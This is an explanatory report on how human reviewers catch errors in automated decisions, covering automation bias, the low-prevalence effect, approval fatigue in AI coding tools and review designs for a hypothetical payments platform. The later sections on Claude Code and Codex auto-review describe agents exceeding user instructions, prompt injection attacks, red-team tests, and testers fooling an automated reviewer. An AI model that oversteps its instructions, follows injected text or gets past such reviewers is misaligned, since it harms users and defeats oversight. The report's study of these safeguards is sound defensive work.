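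The pathologists also accepted the AI estimate more readily when it resembled their own mistaken one. Time pressure increased their overall reliance on the AI system but weakened this tendency, contrary to what Rosbach and colleagues had expected. When hurried, the pathologists may have relied on the system largely regardless of whether it agreed with them. All three pathology papers use the same design and report 28 participants, so together they amount to one piece of evidence.

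### Why published rates of error acceptance differ so much

In the face-matching experiment, participants switched from a correct first answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. These switches made up 1.4% of all their decisions, 18% of the decisions in which the system was wrong, and about 40% of those in which the system was wrong and the participant was initially right.

The pathologists' 7% is a share of all aided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues compare it with rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields, and also cite a combined analysis in which wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. Readers can infer little about the catch rate from these numbers without knowing how often the advice was wrong. Reversals in 7% of cases would mean that wrong advice misled people most of the time if the system was wrong in 10% of cases, but only about one time in seven if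 it was wrong in half of them.

Some reported figures are much higher. In a newsletter article, *The Perils of Automation Bias*, Chierici (2025) credits Dudek and Schulte (2024) with finding that people making time-sensitive decisions follow AI systems into error 30% to 90% of the time. That range is too wide to be of much use for planning. It also can't show that time pressure caused the errors without a comparison with people who had longer to decide.

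### Whether relying on the machine is a mistake

Time pressure can improve results when it makes people more willing to follow a highly reliable system. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller (2009) found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's advice and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and matched or exceeded its accuracy. People searching for targets in a simulated drone task also relied more on an automated aid when hurried, which helped them when the aid was highly reliable and hurt them when it was not.

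Two experiments with simulated luggage screening suggest the benefit is less dependable. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. People worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with an aid of low reliability. In the first experiment, those with an aid saw its advice before inspecting the bag, and time pressure made people less accurate with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after their own inspection, and time pressure harmed performance only among people who worked alone.

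Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The difference between the two experiments may help explain the face-matching results. Hua and colleagues also showed people the advice after they had given a first answer, and there too the aid removed much of the effect of time pressure. The order in which reviewers see the evidence and the advice is therefore one of the choices in designing a review.

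People can also be slightly less accurate with an automated aid than without one. In the 2021 luggage experiment, participants were right 86.3% of the time with automated support and 88.3% without it. Both figures combine people under high and low time pressure.

Researchers disagree about whether time pressure reliably makes people rely more on automation, partly because they measure reliance in different ways. For example, a person may look at less of an image without agreeing with the machine more often. Hua and colleagues describe a medical search experiment in which people with an aid searched the images less when hurried, and they take this as a sign of increased reliance. But Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people can rely less on automation when time is short. Rieger and Manzey studied the question again in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure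 and Automation Support*, in which people searched for target letters in a simulated medical task.

Time pressure may increase reliance on automation simply by making a task harder. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people classifying shapes sought more automated help with difficult items and let it influence them more. Valid cues made them more efficient and invalid cues less efficient. If difficulty is the cause, reviewers will rely on the machine most in unclear cases, where it is also likely to be least accurate. In the face-matching experiment, for example, participants' first answers were less accurate on the six pairs the system got wrong than they were overall.

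### Experienced professionals and newer systems

Wrong advice can mislead experts even when they have all the time they need. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions and no time limit. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy among radiologists at every level of experience, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI support for doctors, Sánchez (2026) reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong. Sánchez treats results from simulated reading experiments as preliminary until confirmed, because people may behave differently when they are responsible for real patients.

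Experience offers only partial protection. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors trained in AI literacy. More time and better training may help, but neither eliminates these errors.

Doctors using a language model also did worse at open-ended diagnosis than the model did alone. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through written cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and stronger models could outperform the doctors using them by even more if doctors use them in the same way.

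Screening programmes have had better results. A Swedish trial with 105,934 women compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and their reading workload was 44% lower. In a trial of colonoscopy, AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Because both trials compared doctors using AI with doctors following standard practice, they show that AI can improve doctors' work. They don't show whether the doctors did better than the AI would have done alone.

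Professionals may also err by trusting a system too little. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes experiments in which Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. The two experiments, with 2,015 people, found strong evidence of *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, and little sign of the automation bias that critics had feared. The reluctance was strongest when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the system's advice made people less reluctant to follow it.

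This result doesn't contradict the medical studies, because the stakes differ and a soldier may have good moral reasons to hesitate that are unrelated to the system's accuracy. But an organisation can't assume that its reviewers will defer to the machine, or that they will resist it. If they resist it, false overturns may be a bigger problem than missed errors.

### Deciding whether to shorten reviews

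In these experiments, time pressure fairly consistently lowered people's unaided accuracy and often increased their reliance on the machine. The experiments have not shown that people under time pressure accept a larger share of the machine's errors, but they are too small to rule this out. There is stronger evidence that people with an accurate aid often do worse than the aid alone, because this result recurs in face matching, luggage screening and diagnosis.

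A payments company or a content moderation team can't use these studies to estimate its own catch rate. Most of the time limits were a few seconds per image, whereas a reviewer with two minutes can look up an account or ask a colleague. Staff also tend to have a fixed amount of time for a whole batch of cases, and Hua and colleagues cite research in which this kind of limit did more harm than a limit on each item.

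The laboratory error rates are also much higher than those of many real systems. Participants in the face-matching experiment saw a wrong decision in about one of every 13 cases, and they knew how often to expect one. On the invented platform, a reviewer of random payments sees one in 200. People are worse at detecting rare signals, so the laboratory results may be too favourable, even without any decline over many approvals in a row. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) recommends evaluating people and algorithms together, and checking how people respond when the technology performs well, moderately and badly. Testing only at the system's usual accuracy would reveal little about what reviewers do when it starts to fail.

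An organisation can still judge a shorter review by counting catches and false overturns separately. If the invented platform cuts its reviews from two minutes to one, its staff can check 1,200 random payments an hour instead of 600, and will see 6 wrong decisions instead of 3. They will catch more errors than before as long as their catch rate, previously 60%, stays above 30%.

The answer depends on how often reviewers make false overturns, which means reversing machine decisions that were correct. The table shows the effect of three false overturn rates, assuming that the catch rate falls from 60% to 45% when reviews are shorter.

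| Invented example | Errors caught per hour | False overturns per hour | Net errors removed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-minute reviews, 0.1% false overturns | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| One-minute reviews, 0.1% false overturns | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| One-minute reviews, 0.2% false overturns | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| One-minute reviews, 0.3% false overturns | 2.7 | 3.6 | −0.9 |

If the false overturn rate stays at 0.1% when staff hurry, the shorter reviews remove slightly more errors. If it rises to 0.3%, the staff introduce more errors than they remove, even though they catch 50% more than before. The platform would have to measure both the catch rate and the false overturn rate at the new speed before making the change permanent.

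## What happens to attention over long runs of approvals

On the invented payments platform, a reviewer who checks payments chosen at random sees about 199 correct ones for every wrong one. People tend to miss a target that rare even when they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. A reviewer who approves decisions all day can suffer from both this and the vigilance decrement, because a long run of correct decisions is tiring and teaches the reviewer to expect another correct one.

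### How often people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 volunteers look for targets in cluttered images. Errors rose about fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, and the volunteers tended to stop searching too soon. In a second experiment with several kinds of target, they missed the rare kinds most, even though other targets appeared often.

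In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same pattern in professionals at work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 specialist radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an added case. Nine months after the last case was added, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

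| Experiment | Who searched | Share of cases with the target | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, mixed targets | Volunteers | 44% | 11% |
| | | 10% | 25% |
| | | 1% | 52% |
| Evans and colleagues | Radiologists | 50% | 12% |
| | | About 1% | 30% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found 7 of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other 8, so the cancers were visible to trained readers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful.

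A reviewer with plenty of practice at catching errors can still miss an unusual one. In a screening game with 78 illegal items, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. On a payments platform, staff who regularly stop a familiar kind of fraud may do much worse with one they meet twice a year, and an average catch rate would not show the difference.

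### Why people miss more when errors are rare

Signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements, distinguishes how well a person can tell a target from everything else (*sensitivity*) from how much evidence the person wants before reporting one (the *criterion*). Someone who wanted to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible would report a target only when

strength of the evidence > (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

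Here p is the prevalence, and the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if a target were present than if none were. When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the evidence must favour a target by more than 1 to 1 at 50% prevalence, 99 to 1 at 1% and 199 to 1 on the invented platform. Hesitating to call a payment wrong is therefore reasonable unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as is often true in fraud and nearly always in cancer screening. If missing a wrong payment cost 50 times as much as delaying a good one, the threshold on the platform would fall from 199 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

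Most of the experimental evidence points to a change in criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no detectable change in sensitivity. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals did not publish weaker results. More than half of the qualifying comparisons were also left out because the necessary data were missing.

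The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, and people come to expect it. Laboratory results may therefore overstate the effect in workplaces where reviewers seldom learn how cases turned out. Routine approvals could still have a similar effect if reviewers treat the absence of visible trouble after each one as proof that approving was right.

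A stricter criterion for reporting may explain only some of the missed cancers, and the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic. If only the criterion had changed, then under the usual signal detection model their false positive rate would have fallen from 27% in the laboratory to about 10% in the clinic. It fell to 20%, and that drop was not statistically significant. However, 50 cases with cancer and 50 without are too few to be sure.

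People may miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, prevalence added little to the prediction of accuracy once mind wandering was taken into account.

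Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect, and one of their results is a reason for more caution. People in the 10% group reported more mind wandering after displays with a target, but not clearly more after displays without one. Since nobody knew beforehand which displays had a target, a real difference in attention should have appeared after both kinds. People who have just spotted a target may be more likely to say they were concentrating, which would account for part of the link.

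Tiredness alone does not explain the effect either. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners checked five sets of bags, with banned objects rare in all but the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the objects in that set, and they kept some of the improvement in the fifth. If they had only been getting tired, they would have done worse as the sets went on. This suggests that seeded errors could help reviewers catch more real errors, as well as measure their catch rate, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and difficult to reduce.

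### Approval prompts in AI coding tools

Many software developers now approve an automated system's decisions throughout the working day. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, both tools pause before many commands to ask the developer for permission. Anthropic calls it *approval fatigue* when these prompts pile up and people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Both companies also offer an automated reviewer that approves or blocks commands in the user's place.

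The largest recent test of such approvals appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the August announcement that automated review would become standard on several subscription plans. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a specially built environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

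The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, so readers can calculate how many commands both blocked and how many neither did.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
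| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a second check by a person would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers blocked just 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed. They blocked about 15% of the commands that it caught. The commands that were hard for the software to catch were apparently hard for people too, so a person approving prompts behind an automated reviewer is a weaker safeguard than one would expect from their separate catch rates.

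Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed level. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got that far or whether the timing of the commands was random. Testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later figure may include a larger share of careless testers.

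Even if the decline is entirely real, it explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers were already missing about five in six dangerous commands near the start. Regular breaks might raise a reviewer's catch rate from 5% back to 17%, which would still be poor. The study also can't show how much of the failure comes from dangerous commands being rare, since no group of testers saw them often. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

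### What a high approval rate can show

A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers have stopped paying attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many are clicking through by reflex. But if almost all the commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will also approve almost all of them. On the invented payments platform, a flawless reviewer of random payments would approve 99.5%. Someone who paid no attention and refused 3% of requests at random would approve 97% and catch almost none of the bad ones.

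In symbols, if q is the share of requests that should be refused, r the catch rate and f the share of good requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses:

approval rate = 1 − q × r − (1 − q) × f

When q is very small, the catch rate, r, barely affects the approval rate. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, raising r from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point. A manager can't work out r from the approval rate without knowing the other two quantities, and counting clicks doesn't reveal them.

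Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for upcoming work, compared with 3% of single commands. Users evidently read some of what the tool shows them. The difference is weaker evidence about whether they catch errors, because a user may reject a safe plan for being too elaborate or not what they had in mind. A plan also leaves much more room for disagreement than a command to list the files in a folder. Still, the figures suggest that people engage more when deciding the direction of the work than when confirming its next step.

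Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, because they show people choosing not to be asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Organisations that rely on frequent prompts may therefore get less checking than they planned, even if users answer every remaining prompt carefully.

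### Automated review at OpenAI

OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands without access to the rest of the computer or the network. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI system that answers these requests in the user's place. By OpenAI's figures, sessions with this system stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode.

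They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

- Codex carried out 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, where no approval was necessary.
- The other 720 needed approval, and each would have interrupted the user in manual mode.
- The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused 7.
- After 4 of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user.

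The automated reviewer approved about 99% of the requests it saw, a higher rate than the 97% that Anthropic treats as a sign of reflexive clicking. Software doesn't get bored, so a high approval rate can have causes other than fading attention. For software and people alike, the approval rate is a poor measure of what share of bad requests the reviewer catches, and the 713 approvals could include several that a careful expert would have refused.

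Trębacz and colleagues estimated the catch rate using artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of those in which Codex overstepped the user's instructions, for example by transferring data or doing something irreversible. It also refused 99.3% of cases from three kinds of *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in a file or web page to take control of the AI system. Across all the kinds of prompt injection they tested, it refused 90.2%, though they considered many of the misses too minor to matter.

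OpenAI's estimate of how smoothly the reviewer works has a different weakness. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. This shows the reviewer seldom gets in the way, which is what they meant to measure. The figure would be a poor measure of safety, though, because users who click through prompts may have approved some requests they should have refused.

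### Whether automated reviewers should replace routine approvals

The case for replacing routine approvals with automated review is strong if people review the way they usually do. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers and did not get worse during the session. It can also check every command, whereas people who tire of being asked switch the prompts off.

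Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. It used an AI model to review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and to pick out those in which Claude Code had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. These made up 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. Also, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that mode's percentage would be lower even if it were no safer.

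Both companies sell the tools they are reporting on, and fewer interruptions make those tools more attractive. Anthropic's announcement also advertises that business customers who adopted automated review complete about 25% more pull requests. The numbers may still be right, but the companies chose the tests, the comparison group and the definition of a dangerous command. Outside researchers would need to repeat the experiment with developers working on projects that matter to them. Such developers might be more careful than paid testers, but they could just as easily be less careful, since the testers knew that someone was watching.

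The type of command matters even more. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while many of the worst mistakes in practice are ordinary commands that go further than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (figures from March 2026) describes a harder test, in which the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions where the AI system had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks reported a much higher miss rate.

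No one knows how well people would have done on the 52 actions. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set favours people by including actions they are known to have caught, and it leaves out any mistake that everybody overlooked. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. An attentive user has an advantage here because they know what they meant.

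Fewer misses would have meant more interruptions. Anthropic's reviewer first applies a quick filter, which on its own missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless commands in a sample of 10,000 real ones. A slower second step re-examines whatever the filter stops, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. An organisation that would lose more from a bad command than from a delay might prefer a different balance, and it should ask a supplier for both figures.

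Tests by outside firms that Anthropic commissioned are encouraging but limited. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, showed Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then adjusted the automated reviewer, and its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the adjusted reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. An organisation can improve an automated reviewer this way and measure the result within days, which is much harder with human reviewers, but it has to repeat the old tests after each change.

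Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several AI models. None succeeded against the three Claude models when the automated reviewer was on. But only about 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when it was off, so the test could show little about the reviewer's effect. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex ran without review and 5.83% of the time with it. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the figures.

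Automated reviewers also fail differently from people. Developers overlook a command for different reasons, and some of their colleagues would have stopped it. A blind spot in an automated reviewer affects everyone who uses it, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI misled their automated reviewer into approving commands. They warn against treating it as a guarantee of security, or as protection against an AI system that deliberately hides its intentions.

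The choice therefore depends on what kind of human review the software would replace. An automated reviewer is a clear improvement for someone who has switched permission prompts off. For someone who reads every command carefully, Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression", and in its August announcement it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Most people probably fall between the two, and closer to the first when they are busy. An organisation can measure its own staff's catch rate before replacing their review with software, instead of assuming that they resemble either Anthropic's testers or the careful reviewers described in its own procedures.

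An automated reviewer's own mistakes also add up when it checks everything. Suppose the invented payments platform had one that matched Anthropic's March figures, catching 83% of errors and wrongly blocking 0.4% of correct decisions. Each hour it would catch about 249 of the 300 wrong payments, compared with the 1.8 that staff catch by reviewing at random. It would also block about 239 correct ones. If it sent all 488 blocked payments to the staff, who can review 600, errors would make up 51% of their queue instead of 0.5%, and the reviewers would no longer be searching for something rare. The 51 errors it missed would take effect without anyone seeing them.

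## Dividing the work between people and machines

An organisation can send staff only the payments that an automated reviewer has blocked. It can also have a person approve every decision, hold decisions so that someone can veto them, check a sample afterwards, have a machine check people's decisions, or have a person and a machine judge each case separately. These arrangements differ most in what happens to a decision that nobody has looked at.

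### Approval and veto

Under *approval before action*, the system queues a proposed decision, and a reviewer examines the evidence and approves, changes or refuses it before the system acts. This suits decisions that are infrequent, consequential and hard to undo. In AI agents, the checkpoint can sit in the program around the language model, as Reid and colleagues describe, so that it applies whether or not the model requests approval. Approval typically fails when there are too many requests, and reviewers either approve them without checking or can't reach them before the decision is due.

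Under *veto after a delay*, the system announces a decision, waits for a fixed time and then acts unless a reviewer stops it. A veto works best when the delay does little harm and someone has a reason to look, such as a manager who gets a notice about a large payment from their own budget. It typically fails when nobody reads the notice, because the decision then goes ahead, whereas a system that required approval would keep waiting.

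A delay doesn't give reviewers any more time in total. If the hypothetical payments platform held every payment for ten minutes, it would have 10,000 payments on hold at any moment, and its staff could read 100 of them before the holds expired, so coverage would still be 1%.

### Exceptions and samples

With *review of exceptions*, the system acts at once on cases that look clear and sends the rest to a reviewer. This makes good use of scarce staff if the system can identify which of its decisions are doubtful. It typically fails when the system is confident but wrong, because no reviewer sees those cases.

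In *review of a sample afterwards*, the system acts on every case, staff carefully check a sample of the completed decisions, and the organisation corrects the errors they find and their causes. This suits large numbers of low-stakes, reversible decisions. It does little for people whose cases fall outside the sample, and it is slow to reveal rare faults. Suppose a new fault affects one payment in 10,000 on the invented platform, or six an hour. A random sample of 600 payments an hour would include an affected payment about once every 17 hours, and about 100 payments would go wrong in that time.

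Even so, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that at high volume, checking a sample of actions from a system with firm limits will catch more errors than asking a person to approve every one. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and proposes an experiment to test it. The prediction fits what happened to the coding testers, but their study didn't include a group that checked samples.

### Machine checks and separate verdicts

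The roles can also be reversed, so that *a person decides and a machine checks*. The person records a decision, the machine compares it with its assessment, and any disagreement goes back to that person or to a colleague. This works well where people already make the decisions and sometimes overlook things. It doesn't save staff any work, because they still have to decide every case. If the machine raises too many false alarms, they may also start to dismiss its alerts.

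ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish mammography study, tested this arrangement. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI system's result. If the AI score exceeded a preset level, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this triple reading did better than conventional reading by two radiologists. A similar check on the invented platform could guard against false overturns. The software would trigger a second opinion whenever a reviewer reversed a decision that it had rated as very safe.

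In the last arrangement, *person and machine judge independently*. Neither sees the other's verdict, and a rule chosen beforehand combines the two or sends disagreements to a third judge. The rule matters a great deal. Suppose the invented platform's staff catch 60% of the payments that should be stopped and wrongly block 0.3% of good ones, while an automated reviewer catches 83% and wrongly blocks 0.4%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the results would be:

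| Rule (invented example) | Bad payments stopped | Good payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either objects | 93.2% | About 0.7% |
| Block only if both object | 49.8% | About 0.001% |

This arrangement suits important cases in which people and machines are both fairly accurate and make different mistakes. It typically fails because they miss the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this with a coincident-failure ratio, which it applies to software that writes code and software that checks it. For two judges, the equivalent is:

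coincident-failure ratio = share of errors both miss / (share the first misses × share the second misses)

A ratio of 1 means that the mistakes are unrelated. The ratio for Anthropic's testers and automated reviewer is about 1.1, based on the published counts. At a ratio of 2, the invented platform's pair would miss 13.6% of bad payments under the "either objects" rule, instead of 6.8%.

A second machine from another supplier may help less than expected, since both may have learned from the same data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a 2026 preprint in which researchers took a majority vote among programs written by five AI models. The vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models' mistakes had been unrelated.

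There is reasonable evidence that a machine can replace one of two human reviewers. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist and the AI system together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a margin of error from no difference to 9% more, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

### Choosing an arrangement

An organisation can choose by asking four questions about each type of decision, in this order:

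1. **Is the decision window longer than a proper review, including the wait in the queue?** If it isn't, the organisation can hold the decision to lengthen the window, or let the machine act within pre-set limits. If neither is possible and a mistake would be intolerable, it shouldn't automate the decision.
2. **Can the organisation reverse the decision before it does lasting harm?** If so, the machine can usually act first, and staff can review exceptions or a sample. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats this as the most important criterion, because reversing an error turns it into a cost.
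3. **What does an error cost?** Approval before action is worth the delay when an irreversible error is expensive. When it is cheap, a veto period or a sample may be enough.
4. **Who is more accurate on this type of case?** The answer requires a test of people alone, the machine alone and both together, since the pair can do worse than the machine alone. If people are better, they can decide while the machine checks. If the machine is better, reviewers should overturn it only when they have information it lacked. If they are about equally good but miss different cases, they can judge separately.

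*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also allows the machine more freedom if a reliable independent check exists, such as a fixed rule that compares two account numbers. The machine should have less freedom if an adversary can shape the information it receives, as a fraudster can. The paper always reserves some decisions for people, including changing the limits, replacing a model and disabling a control. It is a conceptual framework for software security, and it leaves each organisation to decide what counts as high or low risk.

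The next table applies the four questions to three kinds of payment on the invented platform. The figures are also invented, and they add up to the platform's hourly totals of 60,000 payments and 1,200 minutes of review time.

| Invented example | Card payment in a shop | First transfer to a new payee | Large business payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments per hour | 57,990 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Decision window | 2 seconds | 10 minutes | 4 hours |
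| Can the platform reverse it? | Yes, by a refund or a second attempt | Rarely | No |
| Typical cost of an error | $40 | $3,000 | $400,000 |
| Who is more accurate? | The machine | The machine, unless staff phone the customer | Neither, and they miss different cases |
| Arrangement | The machine acts within pre-set limits, and staff check a sample | The machine releases clear cases, and staff approve the rest | Staff and machine judge separately, and both must agree to release it |
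| Staff time | 200 minutes for 100 reviews | 800 minutes for 400 reviews | 200 minutes for 10 reviews |

Overall coverage falls from 1% to 0.85% because reviewers spend 20 minutes on each payout. That is sensible if the figures are right, since missing one bad payout costs as much as missing 10,000 bad card payments. The payouts need their own reviewers, because a 20-minute case in the general queue would delay the transfers behind it.

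The platform must also decide what to do with a doubtful transfer that nobody has reviewed after ten minutes. If it released the transfer automatically, transfers at the busiest times would go through unless a reviewer blocked them, instead of waiting for approval, and reviewers are least likely to block a transfer when they are busiest. Since the platform can rarely get the money back, it would do better to keep holding the transfer and tell the customer why.

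### How the MASAI trial divided mammograms by risk

The best evidence that division by risk can work comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography whose detection and workload results appeared earlier. A randomly chosen half of the women received the standard two readings. For the other half, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the division as follows.

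| AI score | Radiologists | Help from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low risk) | One | The score |
| 8–9 (intermediate risk) | One | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 (high risk) | Two | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| No score, for example after a software failure | Two, as usual | None |

Only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group scored 10, which is why that group needed 44% fewer readings. Hernström and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group. The number of consensus meetings hardly changed, so the programme didn't simply shift the work to those meetings.

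Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to display the marks only after reading the images themselves. The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, hoping that knowing cancer was rare among low-scoring images would reduce false alarms and that knowing it was more common among high-scoring ones would reduce misses. In effect, they used the score to counteract the low-prevalence effect where it would do the most harm.

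The radiologists didn't defer to the system. It labelled about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and they were told to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled 38.9% of these women. The higher detection rate (338 cancers against 262) came with almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765).

The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. This rate was used because more detections don't prove that screening missed fewer dangerous cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no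 more than 20% worse, since the margin of error ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

Newspapers reported this as a 12% reduction. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial therefore supports the claim that fewer readings did not lead to many more missed cancers, but it does not show that they reduced the number missed.

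Screening caught 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, a statistically significant difference. This comparison needs some care because two large groups formed at random should develop about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The extra 65 or so probably include cancers that would otherwise have been found after the two years, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help separate the two. Encouragingly, the AI group had no more low-grade early cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless.

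The radiologists had both the marks and the division by score, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. It also used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of screening experience. "Our study does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI," Gommers said in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

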